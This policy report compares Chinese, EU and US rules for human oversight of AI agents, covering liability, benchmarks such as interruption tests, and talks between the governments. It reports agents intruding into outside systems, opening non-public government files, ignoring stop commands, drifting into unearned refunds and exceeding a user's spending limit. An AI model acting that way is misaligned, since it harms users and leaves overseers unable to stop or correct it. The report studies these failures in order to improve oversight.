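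However, the company that supplies the software can be a legal agent. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a repeatedly rejected job applicant alleged that Workday's screening software discriminated on grounds including race and age. In 2024 a federal court in California let the case continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. The ruling came early in the case and did not decide whether Workday had discriminated.

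Some US states have also begun to stop defendants from avoiding liability by blaming an AI system. Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they were not careless or that the system did not cause the loss. Utah has a narrower rule for consumer protection cases.

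Rossini's *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (2026) argues that there are fundamental gaps in liability for agents, especially for AI model developers, because victims usually have no contract with the developer and American courts generally don't allow negligence or product liability claims for purely financial losses. The frontier laws in California and New York don't fill this gap, because they give victims no right to sue for a breach. A developer that fails to report an incident can therefore pay a penalty to the state while the people affected by the incident recover nothing.

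### A desk the user did not order

Suppose a user asks a phone's shopping agent to buy an ordinary desk for up to 1,500 yuan. When setting up the phone, the user had clicked a general consent that lets the agent "place orders and make payments". The agent orders a made-to-measure desk for 4,800 yuan and pays with the stored card without asking again.

In China, the order probably binds the user under Article 48 of the E-Commerce Law. Agency law leads to much the same result. An act beyond a representative's authority normally binds the user only if the user later agrees to it, but Article 172 of the Civil Code protects a shop that had good reason to believe the representative had authority. The shop could rely on the fact that the order came from the user's own account.

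The user could ask a court to cancel the contract for a serious misunderstanding (重大误解) within 90 days of discovering it. A 2022 interpretation by the Supreme People's Court extends this remedy to cases where a third party passes on a message incorrectly, and an agent that garbles an instruction is a similar case. If the court cancels the contract, the user may have to compensate a shop that has already cut the wood.

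The user's better claim is against the agent's provider. The provider would cite the user's general consent, and the user would answer that the limit for this task was 1,500 yuan. Article 929 of the Civil Code supports the user by analogy, because it requires a person who exceeds the authority given in a mandate to compensate the client for the loss. This helps the user when the phone assistant is free, because the same article makes an unpaid helper liable for other mistakes only if they involve intent or gross negligence.

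Proof could be the main obstacle. People's Daily Online reported in November that an agent that acts without asking may leave no approval record, so users have good reason to save their original instructions. Cui describes a system from Ant Group that links each agent to the party responsible for it and keeps key evidence after a transaction. This could help if the user can access the evidence.

In the EU, the order would probably bind the user in most countries, though this depends on national law. A consumer can normally withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days, unless the goods were made to their specifications. The new Product Liability Directive doesn't cover the loss because it is purely financial. EU rules on digital services do require the agent to work as promised, even if the user paid with personal data instead of money. The user could end the agreement with the provider,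 but compensation for the desk depends on national law.

An American user is in the weakest position. The order would normally be binding, and no general federal law gives consumers a right to return goods bought online. A court might cancel the purchase if the shop had reason to know of the mistake, but here it probably did not. Disputing the charge with the card company could also fail, because the user gave the agent the card. The agent provider's terms may limit its liability to a small sum and require private arbitration.

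| Question | China | EU | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the order bind the user? | Probably | Probably, under national law | Probably, under state law |
| Could the user return a standard desk? | Usually, within 7 days | Yes, within 14 days | Only if the shop or state law allows it |
| Can the user cancel the made-to-measure desk? | Possibly, for a serious misunderstanding | Depends on national law | Unlikely |
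| Can the user claim from the provider? | Yes, mainly in contract | Yes, but damages depend on national law | Yes, subject to the provider's terms |

If the agent had shown the user the price and the words "made to measure" before payment, the provider would have a much better defence in all three systems. General consent at setup proves only that the user wanted an agent that could shop.

### The overseer as scapegoat

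A company can appoint an overseer mainly to have someone to blame. The American researcher Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because the overseer takes the blame and protects the company and its technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers.

In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at a phone. Investigators found that Uber had poor safety procedures and had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver was at fault, but Uber had designed a job that required one person to stay alert for hours in a car that rarely needed help.

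Chinese civil law gives employees some protection. Under Article 1191 of the Civil Code, the employer compensates outsiders for harm that staff cause in their work, and can recover the money only from an employee who acted deliberately or with gross negligence. If the person approving the agency's refunds misses one bad request among 300, the agency should bear the customer's loss. If the agency deducts its own losses from the employee's wages, the deductions can't exceed 20% of monthly pay and must leave the employee at least the minimum wage.

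These rules don't prevent dismissal. Several Chinese laws also allow fines on the individuals directly responsible for a company's breach, up to one million yuan in serious cases under the Personal Information Protection Law. The January draft guide from TC260's secretariat asks organisations to name the person with primary responsibility for an application's safety. It would make sense to name a senior manager who can refuse to deploy the agent, because naming the clerk who watches it would create the scapegoat that Elish describes.

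A 2022 opinion from the Supreme People's Court bars AI from replacing judges in deciding cases and leaves judicial responsibility with the judges. *司法领域智能体技术应用指南* (Meng and Liu, 2026), a guide from a Shenzhen court and three research institutions, calls for power and responsibility to match and warns that agents could hollow out judges' core powers. A judge who signs an agent's draft without time to read the file would remain fully responsible for a decision that the agent had mostly made.

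The EU's duty to give overseers competence, authority and support offers them a useful defence, because an employee can point out that the employer failed to provide enough time or training. No binding Chinese rule written for agents provides such a defence yet, so a Chinese employee would have to rely on the general test of gross negligence. Courts could apply that test fairly by asking whether the overseer had enough time and information to notice the agent's mistake, and a working way to stop it.

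## What Chinese researchers argue and have tested

To judge an overseer fairly, a court needs to know whether the agent would have obeyed an order to stop. Chinese laboratories have begun testing this, mostly since 2025. Chinese scholars also disagree about how much an agent should do on its own. Much of their recent debate starts from the intrusion by OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026.

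### Zeng Yi on loss of control

Zeng Yi, an AI researcher with a chair at Renmin University, attributes the intrusion to how the models were trained, without assuming that the agents meant any harm. In CCTV's *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？* (2026), Zeng says that models learned from the many examples on the internet of people solving problems by immoral means, and that developers then did too little to teach them that such means are unacceptable.

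If this is right, a supervisor who checks only an agent's goal will miss the danger in how the agent pursues it. For example, a travel agency might make a harmless request for forty cheap rooms, but its agent might use a password stolen from a rival agency to get the discount.

Zeng thinks that some decisions should stay with people, which matches the reserved decisions in the Implementation Opinions. Zeng also thinks that better guardrails and outside regulation would have prevented most such escapes, and that self-discipline by companies is not enough because they do not fully know the newest risks either. Zeng therefore wants neutral bodies between companies and the government to look for problems that companies have missed.

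An incident in CCTV's report is a good argument for having outside monitors. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a health insurance statistics site run by the Australian government. OpenAI didn't tell the government until 10 September, when it emailed a public mailbox. A monitor with access to OpenAI's logs might have told the government sooner. Zeng's own research group tests models and could become such a monitor, so governments would need rules on who chooses and pays the monitors.

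Sun Chenghao, a security researcher at Tsinghua University, told CCTV that calls at this year's UN meetings for human control had become more specific. Experts used to explore the risks through scenarios, and now they can also investigate real cases.

### Fixed limits or room for trial and error

In *AI 智能体失控风险*, an article for the business newspaper Economic Observer, Fang (2026) calls for much firmer limits on agents' autonomy. Fang would forbid any single agent to combine permission to read and write files, unrestricted internet access and the ability to run code remotely. Companies would also have to keep autonomous networked agents out of critical infrastructure such as energy, transport, healthcare and finance. Developers who harm third parties through poor configuration or monitoring would pay punitive damages.

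Splitting permissions makes sense, because an attacker who hijacks an agent with no internet access cannot easily send a company's files anywhere. But coding agents often need all three permissions, and a developer could evade the rule by dividing them between two agents that pass work to each other. To prevent this, the rule would have to cover the combined permissions of connected agents.

In *防范AI“失控”，中美如何合作*, a comment piece for Yicai, Zheng (2026) draws a more cautious conclusion from the same incident. Zheng argues that an escape during a test shows that a model can cross its limits, but not how often this would happen in ordinary use or how much damage it would do. Governments should estimate both before choosing a remedy, in Zheng's view. Zheng opposes a general halt to research and deployment, and wants low-risk uses to have room for trial and error.

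Zheng also asks governments to account for the downsides of restrictions, such as slower improvements in healthcare and transport. To show what is at stake, Zheng cites a World Trade Organization simulation in which AI raises world output by 12% to 13% by 2040. The simulation assumes that countries narrow the digital divide and adopt suitable policies. It does not estimate how much a particular safety rule would reduce this gain, so it adds little to the case against any one rule.

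Fang and Zheng both distrust doomsday stories and want tighter control of behaviour that has already occurred. They disagree about sectors such as healthcare. Fang would keep autonomous agents out because a failure could be so serious, while Zheng's method requires an estimate of both the risk and the benefits patients would lose if agents were kept out. Fang's ban is easier to enforce and seems right for an agent that could switch off part of a power grid without approval. Zheng's approach is better for a hospital agent whose drafts a doctor checks, and Fang's ban might not cover that agent, since it does not act alone.

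Other scholars doubt that rules can remove the conflict between autonomy and control. Yu Guoming (2026), who studies communication at Beijing Normal University, describes a "permission paradox" (权限悖论) in OpenClaw. The broad permissions that make the agent efficient also create systemic risk, and Yu considers this conflict inevitable. Close supervision then reduces the efficiency that people wanted from the agent, even if reviewers never tire of approving its actions, because every pause slows it down.

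*中國人工智能立法* (2026), an essay in the Hong Kong journal Twenty-First Century, opposes early, strict and comprehensive regulation because AI systems differ so much in ability and use. It traces many risks to a mismatch between a system's power to act (能) and its wisdom (智). That argument could still justify tight limits on a powerful agent with poor judgement, so the essay is closer to Fang's position than its opposition to strict rules suggests.

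Approval may also come too late to preserve a user's control. In *大模型代理的风险治理* (2026), Zhang and Wang, two legal scholars at the China University of Political Science and Law, associate agents with "AI paternalism" and describe screening information as one of an agent's main tasks. A traveller who approves one of three hotels offered by an agent never sees the ones it left out.

At China's national computing congress in October 2026, a speaker proposed four limits that would leave agents considerable freedom. According to Li's report for China Youth Daily, an agent could plan but not rewrite its ultimate goal, and improve itself but not approve its own evolution. It could use resources and tools but not expand its resources or permissions by itself. Companies can enforce the limits on resources and permissions with budgets and access controls outside the model. The limit on goals is harder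 to enforce. Wei Tao, Ant Group's chief technology security officer, told the congress that agents work mainly in natural language, which is too ambiguous to mark the boundaries of control precisely.

### The Shanghai framework and its evaluations

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise for AI safety, published their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. It is separate from TC260's framework, although both now have a version 2.0. The Shanghai framework sets "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes, including loss of control, and "yellow lines" for early warnings that call for stronger safeguards.

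*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a series of technical reports from the laboratory, applies these ideas to real models. The first report (2025) covered seven areas, including deception and self-replication. Liu, Yu and colleagues (February 2026) updated five of them, using 13 models from Chinese and American developers.

Their experiments most relevant to supervisors concern "mis-evolution", in which an agent becomes less safe as it adds to its own memory and tools. For example, a travel agency's agent might record in its memory that customers who receive refunds give it top ratings, then start refunding people who are not entitled to refunds. The agent is then less safe than it was when someone approved it at launch. Liu and colleagues found that safety reminders and other instructions in the prompt gave only superficial protection, which supports the advice to enforce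 approval through permissions and tools.

Flaws in only 1% to 5% of a model's training examples were enough to make it dishonest on other subjects too. But Liu and colleagues saw no clear loss of safety in agents that used Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They chose their models by 31 January 2026, and developers have since replaced many of them. Their five areas also cover what models do, not how well a person can supervise them.

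*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adapts the Shanghai framework to models that anyone can download. Many safeguards depend on the developer being able to restrict access, monitor use or withdraw a release, which is largely impossible once a model is public. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to act on warning signs earlier, before release.

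The framework leaves loss of control out of its list of risks, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. This is questionable, because a developer can withdraw a closed model that turns out to resist shutdown, but not an open one. Z.AI, which helped write the framework, releases open models.

### Do models obey an interruption?

Zeng's group has carried out the most direct Chinese test of whether AI models obey a stop command. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 22 models across 94 kinds of risk. The researchers found no standard test of how agents respond when a person interrupts a long task, so they wrote one. In it, the model has a strong incentive to finish the task, and the researchers count how often it fails to respond correctly to the interruption.

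In another test, Tong and colleagues described scenarios to the models and had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge the answers. Some scenarios concerned loss of control, such as acquiring resources or resisting shutdown. Others concerned loss of human agency, where people depend on AI so heavily that they stop thinking and deciding for themselves. The table gives the results for six models. Lower figures are safer.

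| Model | Violations when interrupted | Unsafe answers on loss of control | Unsafe answers on loss of human agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2% | 7% | 37% |
| GLM-4.7 | 5% | 43% | 94% |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 17% | 93% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 33% | 50% | 88% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 10% | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 0% | 41% |

GPT-5.2 gave no unsafe answers about loss of control but failed every interruption test. Doubao Seed 1.8 did very badly on the questions but fairly well on the interruption tests. A company that chose a model by its answers about shutdown could get one that doesn't stop when staff interrupt it, so tests of an agent's behaviour should carry more weight than tests of its answers.

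The exact figures are less reliable. Three models from different developers failed 100% of the interruption tests, which may partly reflect how the researchers set up or scored the tests. Two other models have scores of 0.11 and 0.09 in a column of percentages, but these are probably fractions that should read 11% and 9%.

Tong and colleagues also report high failure rates for "scalable oversight", but they measured this with difficult science questions, without any human supervision. Their interruption test measures only whether the model complies with a stop command, so a company would have to test separately whether it can cut off the agent's access from outside.

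### When a phone agent should ask

An agent that asks at the right moment needs fewer interruptions. *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026), on a phone agent from the manufacturer vivo, describes a benchmark in which close to 40% of tasks require interaction with the user. An agent passes by responding appropriately at the right moment, which may mean pausing before it finishes. The developers argue that when a step on a real phone needs confirmation, asking the user is usually better than deciding for them. They also want the benchmark to include at least a few tasks that involve money, private data or irreversible changes, because otherwise an agent that acts regardless of the request would score higher than it should.

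*InquireMobile* (2025) presents a way to train phone agents to ask for help and a test of 190 instructions in 22 sub-categories. For some instructions, the app is logged out and the agent has to ask the user to log in. Other instructions are ambiguous, and the researchers record the user's real intention separately to check the result. The test averages fewer than nine instructions per sub-category, so it can reveal a general weakness but is too small to compare agents on one type of request.

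Developers also need a rule for when an agent should contact a person. *A2H* (2026), a proposed protocol for communication between agents and people, requires contact when the agent's confidence in its next action falls below a set threshold, when the action is irreversible, or when the agent gets stuck in a loop or runs out of steps. The agent tells the person why it is making contact, what has happened so far and what it needs from them.

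The confidence trigger is the weakest, since an agent that confidently mistakes Suzhou for Shanghai will not ask the user. The trigger for irreversible actions is more reliable because developers can mark payments and deletions in advance, regardless of how confident the agent is. An agent that lacks such a trigger may carry out sensitive or high-stakes tasks without the user's awareness or approval. *OS-Sentinel* (2025), a study of safety in phone agents, calls this "over-automation" and lists it as a safety problem in its own right.

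### China Mobile's benchmark

China Mobile has proposed a much broader set of tests to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides 55 metrics into four dimensions. Model-native security concerns the underlying model, and interaction security covers inputs, outputs and permissions. Operational security concerns the agent's behaviour while running on its own, and basic security includes data, tools and logs. Each metric is the share of test cases that the agent passes, with a late or missing response counted as a failure.

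The table shows the six most relevant metrics of human intervention, with scores out of 100 from the draft's two case studies, which cover OpenClaw and an agent called Hermes.

| Metric | What the agent should do | OpenClaw | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk authorisation | Accept batch approval that ends with the session and that the user can revoke | Not reported | Not reported |
| Medium-risk authorisation | Ask again for each operation | Not reported | Not reported |
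| High-risk takeover | Pause and hand control to a person | Not reported | Not reported |
| Emergency shutdown | Stop on command and leave no process running | Not reported | 66.7 |
| Dynamic permissions | Ask for confirmation before exceeding its permissions | 0 | 100 |
| Labels and filing | Show its identity, require manual review of high-risk operations and have a public filing | Not reported | 100 |

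The three levels of authorisation make a policy idea testable in a laboratory. To test takeover, the evaluator triggers a large transfer and checks whether the agent pauses, asks for a person, and avoids recording account numbers or passwords. Unfortunately, neither case study reports this metric, which is the closest to human oversight in the ordinary sense.

The metrics also cover only what happens up to the point when the agent asks for confirmation, so an agent could pass every one of them with a confirmation screen that nobody understands. Hermes got full marks for dynamic permissions, but Han and colleagues describe the evaluation as fully automated, so the score is little evidence of whether a real employee would have caught a mistake. Hermes scored zero for preventing excessive agency, which includes using sensitive tools without explicit authorisation.

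OpenClaw scored 15.53 overall and Hermes 57.3. Both scores fall in the high-risk category, in which an operator must take the agent offline. The totals are only rough guides, because Han and colleagues chose different metrics and weights for the two agents. They also gave OpenClaw 25 points for model-native security, although both metrics listed for that dimension scored zero. A zero for that dimension would lower OpenClaw's total to about 9.8.

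The proposal is an individual draft for information and has no force. It expires on 6 January 2027 unless its authors renew it.

### From research to standards

The clearest link between Chinese research and standards is that some of the same people are involved in both. Zhou Bowen, director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, co-wrote the February 2026 evaluation and chairs TC260's working group on AI. He also sits on the steering committee of *Singapore Consensus 2026*, an international report on research priorities for AI safety, alongside Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua and Brian Tse of Concordia AI. *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (Yang et al., 2026), a Fudan University report on superintelligence, lists an expert from CESI, which houses TC260's secretariat. These contacts give researchers a chance to influence a standard, but do not show that they have done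 so.

Researchers cite Chinese standards and guidance more often than those documents cite research. Tse and colleagues cite TC260's advice that developers of open models and open-source communities should work together to disclose risks and prevent misuse. Han and colleagues list a Chinese national standard on generative AI among their references, along with NIST's framework and the EU AI Act. TC260 refers only to industry reports in Framework 3.0's passage on models that resist shutdown, so it is unclear whether any Chinese evaluation contributed to it.

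Shared terms are also weak evidence that TC260 drew on this research. Tong and colleagues tested "safe interruptibility" in February, and TC260 listed interruptibility as a concern in September. But Tong and colleagues trace the idea to earlier DeepMind research, which TC260's drafters could have read. TC260 also has its own grading method and has not adopted the red and yellow lines from Shanghai.

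According to CCTV, Framework 3.0 calls for mandatory human approval at key decision points and a unique identity for each agent. Zeng supports giving every agent an identity, but engineers and security agencies in several countries had already recommended similar measures, so the idea can't be credited to any single study. The legal scholar Wen Yuheng told CCTV News that agents are getting new attention because what they do online now affects the physical world.

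China Mobile has the best chance of turning its research into law because it leads the drafting of the mandatory standard on agent security. Han and colleagues don't specify how long an agent must wait for a person or what it should do if nobody answers, so the drafters will have to decide both if they adopt China Mobile's takeover test.

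## Where Chinese, EU and US rules could share norms

If China's mandatory standard on agents includes a takeover test like China Mobile's, passing it would currently count for very little in the EU or the US. But a company might still be able to sell much the same software in all three markets, because Chinese, European and American texts often call for similar behavior from agents.

### Three degrees of interoperability

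Two sets of rules are interoperable if complying with one helps a company comply with the other. The lowest degree of interoperability is shared wording, because two governments can both call for "human control" and have different products in mind. A shared control goes further, because the same feature meets both sets of rules. For example, a payment system that rejects any payment without an employee's approval code works the same way in every country. The highest degree is shared testing, where authorities in one country accept test results from another, so a company doesn't have to pay to repeat the tests.

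AI agents have no international testing scheme like the one for electrical goods. Under that scheme, certification bodies in China, the US and many European countries recognise each other's test reports for kettles, lamps and similar products, so a manufacturer needs extra tests only for national differences such as voltage.

Governments can't assume that they use the same terms. In September 2026 the White House and China's State Council announced the same talks under different names. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a news report, quotes the American text as "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese text as "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, explains that President Trump's order on the new name defines super intelligence as American law already defines AI, but also asks for a new definition to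 put to Congress. If Congress narrows the term, China could count an incident that the US would not.

### The five mechanisms compared

The table rates each pair of systems by the highest degree that their current texts would support. It compares the texts' provisions, not how strictly they are enforced.

| Mechanism | China and the EU | China and the US | EU and the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved decisions | Wording: both let people challenge solely automated decisions, on different terms | None: no official US counterpart to the user's final say | Wording: both provide for human review, in different cases |
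| Approval | Control: one approval gate can serve both | Control: one gate can serve both, mostly by choice | Control: one gate can serve both, but only the EU will bind companies |
| Identity and records | Control, for logs only: both have a six-month minimum | Wording: both want agents identified, but only China plans a national code | Wording: the EU focuses on logs, the US on identity |
| Stopping | Control: a stop function outside the model suits both | Control: emergency shutdown overlaps with fail-safes | Control: a safe state is close to a fail-safe |
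| Responsibility | Wording: both divide duties by role, but compensate victims differently | Wording: both usually bind users to an agent's orders | Wording: similar rules on orders, different ones on damage |

Approval and stopping are the best candidates for shared norms because they are mostly engineering problems. A button that cuts off an agent's access works the same way regardless of whom the law protects, so a vendor can copy it from one product to another. Reserved decisions and responsibility are weaker candidates because they do depend on whom the law protects, and a vendor can't give a German customer's job applicants the rights of a Chinese phone user.

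No two of the three jurisdictions share testing. The EU AI Act comes closest to allowing it, by letting foreign testing bodies certify high-risk systems if their country has an agreement with the EU. For most uses in Annex III, the provider assesses its own system, so it could include a Chinese laboratory's report in its evidence without such an agreement, though a European authority would not have to accept the report's findings.

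### International and European standards

The main international forum is SC 42, the AI committee that the standards organisations ISO and IEC run together. Its members are national standards bodies, including those of China, the US and most EU countries, and the American body provides its secretariat.

ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), SC 42's project 42105, became a draft international standard in November 2025, which means that national bodies could vote on it. It covers human control and monitoring of AI systems in all types of organisation, and extends an earlier technical specification on controllability. The German standards body took public comments on the draft until 16 February 2026. It is unconfirmed whether the final version has been published. The final version will be guidance, so its most likely contribution is a common vocabulary, including terms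 such as "intervention" and "takeover".

A published standard could still influence binding rules. World Trade Organization members, including China, the EU and the US, must generally base their technical regulations on relevant international standards where suitable ones exist. China's mandatory standard on agents would be a technical regulation. If its drafters define human intervention very differently from SC 42, other members could ask them why.

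China has adopted one SC 42 standard on AI management, ISO/IEC 42001, as the recommended national standard GB/T 45081-2024. ISO/IEC (2023) intended it for organisations of any size that provide or use AI systems. A company that follows it sets an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and audits itself. The European bodies also have a draft adoption, and American companies can seek certification. This makes it the most widely shared norm, but a certificate covers a company's management and not its products, so a certified company could still sell an agent without a working stop button.

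For the same reason, the EU is unlikely to accept ISO/IEC 42001 as proof of compliance with the AI Act. The European standards bodies are writing their own standards, including one on quality management and one on oversight. The oversight draft, part 3 of CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, contains both requirements and guidance, mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market, in any sector. Once the Commission lists it, following it would create a presumption of compliance. A Chinese exporter will therefore get more legal certainty from the European standard than from SC 42's, although it had much less say in writing the European one.

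Foreign companies have a small opportunity to influence Chinese standards. SESEC's *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026) reports that TC260 created a study group to compare Chinese and international standards and help China propose new ones. The AI working group, which has American and European member companies, also discussed two projects to translate standards into foreign languages. Translations would help foreign suppliers read the standards and comment on them.

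### What Singapore's experts agreed on

In May 2026 Singapore hosted a meeting on AI safety research that led to two reports. One of them, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), lists more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They include staff of Alibaba, Huawei and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology; OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft; and the EU's AI Office and the French research institute Inria. They contributed as individuals, so the report does not commit any company or government. But some of them help write the rules in their own jurisdictions, and they now have a shared list of research priorities to work from.

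The main report covers research priorities, and the companion report sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Under the three design principles, an agent should have minimal access, an identity that others can trace, and records that people can audit. Under the three principles for testing and release, developers should check an agent before deployment, prepare it for attacks and keep groups of agents stable. Under the other four, people should be able to monitor a running agent, interrupt it, understand its decisions and oversee it. These principles, which people from all three systems helped to formulate, cover most of the technical controls compared above.

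The clearest agreement is on least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its current task requires. Singapore's government, NIST's consortium and China's AI industry alliance all recommend some version of it. China's industry ministry also tells organisations not to let agents use administrator privileges. This is all advice, which is easier to agree on than a rule with fines, and Casper and Mindermann note that no regulation enforces the principle yet.

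For interruptibility, the companion report recommends switches that can stop a single task, a session or the whole system, and that the agent cannot access. Human oversight is less settled. The report argues that people cannot approve every action in a long task, and that companies should relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. This is sensible for work the agent has done many times, but sending a thousand correct meeting invitations is poor evidence that it will handle a bank transfer correctly. Companies should therefore relax the requirements separately for each type of action, and hardly ever for irreversible actions.

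The companion report also leaves out two important subjects. The first is the retirement of agents, on which Chinese guidance is more developed and could be a model for others. The second is agents that work exactly as their developers built them but pursue the wrong goals.

Engineers have gone further than the experts by drafting a technical framework for authorising agents' actions, written by Alibaba with the American companies Cisco and Okta. It includes a secure way to pass authority along a chain of agents, which matters if a Chinese travel agency's agent is to book a room through an American hotel's agent. Although still a draft, the framework is better evidence of convergence than a list of principles, because the companies had to agree on details that software can carry out.

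### Talks between Washington and Beijing

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement shows that the two governments can agree on human control when an accident would be a disaster for both. It is a very narrow precedent for AI agents because it covers one decision that only a few people can make. It also gives neither side a way to verify the other's compliance.

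Two years later the leaders seem to have gone further. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is the US account of a conversation, and "involved" could mean approving each strike or only setting a weapon's limits in advance.

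China and the US hold separate talks on civilian AI. They discussed an official dialogue in May 2026 and held the first round in September. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the round took place within their trade consultations. That gives AI a regular place on the agenda, but a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt the dialogue. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the leaders' September summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Instead, each government announced another round by November and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

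The incident channel is the most practical result. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) quotes Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, who says the channel requires both sides to recognise shared vulnerabilities but not to trust each other first. Sun wants named contacts, a classification of incidents and emergency procedures. A classification would also help companies, because the two governments would have to agree on when an agent is out of control.

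Past channels give reason to doubt that the new mechanism will work. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after US planes bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told them the question is whether the countries will use the new mechanism effectively. As of mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Companies have no part in it so far, although an AI developer will often be the first to know that its agent has broken into a system.

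In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang also proposed a broader forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which would be based in Shanghai and help countries coordinate their AI policies, rules and technical standards. The same week, the White House published an AI plan that included countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies. The organisation could spread Chinese standards among countries that have none of their own, but China and the US are unlikely to use it to agree on shared standards.

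### Two forms of self-regulation

American and Chinese companies made separate promises in the autumn of 2026. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and give staff enough power to stop models from breaking into computer systems. An independent auditor would assess these controls, and a committee of each company's board would review the reports.

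Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, note that the accord leaves open turning these steps into law. For now it has no enforcement mechanism. Görgen objects that no public authority receives the audit reports. This is a serious weakness because a board that learns of a dangerous fault shortly before a product launch has a strong commercial reason to keep quiet about it.

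Twenty organisations launched a Chinese pact on agents in Wuzhen on 4 November. *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists its eight measures, including trust mechanisms, security defences, better internal governance and user protection. Other measures promote agents by connecting different companies' systems and speeding up their use in industry. The founders accept oversight by industry associations and the public, but the pact as reported does not mention an outside auditor.

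| | White House commitment | Chinese pact |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | Developers of the most powerful models, and a chipmaker | Technology companies and research bodies, led by a state academy |
| Subject | Risks from frontier models | Development, connection and safety of agents |
| Who checks | External auditor and a board committee | Industry associations and the public |
| Penalty | None announced | None reported |

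The two promises could complement each other because the American one is stronger on checking and the Chinese one covers more of what an agent's users deal with. Neither specifies when a person must approve an action.

Earlier promises had mixed results. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues) scored companies on what they had publicly disclosed about their 2023 commitments. The average score was 52%, although OpenAI reached 83%. The average for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, was only 17%. Some companies may have done more than they published, especially on security, but customers and foreign regulators can't rely on measures they don't know about.

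### The case for convergence and the case against

The best reason to expect convergence is that agents fail in the same ways whatever the country's law, for example by losing an instruction or misusing a password. Incidents also cross borders, as when OpenAI's agents opened files on an Australian government site. Companies that sell abroad also want to build each control only once. Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for China-US cooperation promising after the leaders' May meeting, and the incident channel that followed gives this view some support.

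The obstacles affect the five mechanisms unequally. Differences in legal force are less of a problem than they seem, because a company can install an approval gate to meet EU requirements and leave it switched on in Texas, where it isn't required. But the consequences of removing the gate differ by jurisdiction, so a vendor under pressure to cut costs may weaken it first in countries where it is voluntary.

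The American preference for voluntary rules affects treaties more than products. At the Shenzhen meeting, Trump opposed global regulation of AI while Xi called for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A binding agreement on human oversight is therefore very unlikely at present. Voluntary technical standards remain possible, and they are the form of cooperation the US has been most open to.

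Content control is a deeper conflict. Chinese rules require AI services to respect political limits that the EU and the US don't impose. These limits have little effect on a stop button, but they affect logging. A regulator could use the same log to see which payments an agent made and which banned articles a user asked it to find. European customers may therefore refuse Chinese logging even if they accept the Chinese approval gate.

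Data localisation, the requirement to keep data within a country, limits who can inspect those logs. China requires critical infrastructure operators and companies that handle large amounts of personal data to store it in the country. It also bars companies from giving data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement without official approval. The EU also restricts exports of personal data, and the US limits bulk transfers of sensitive data to China. The three could agree on a log format, but these rules may still prevent investigators in one jurisdiction from seeing logs kept in another.

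Export controls affect which AI models companies can use more than how people supervise them. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that big disputes over AI chips and export controls remained after the November meeting. If companies in each country have to use different chips and models, they can still share the design of an oversight control, but they have to test it with each model.

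Distrust of foreign testing is the main obstacle to the highest degree of interoperability. In September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying the output of American models, which China denied. An agency that suspects a company of copying is unlikely to accept its safety certificate. The US also keeps its own testing methods secret. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that only selected companies would see how the government plans to vet frontier models. Chinese and European regulators can't accept the results without access to the test.

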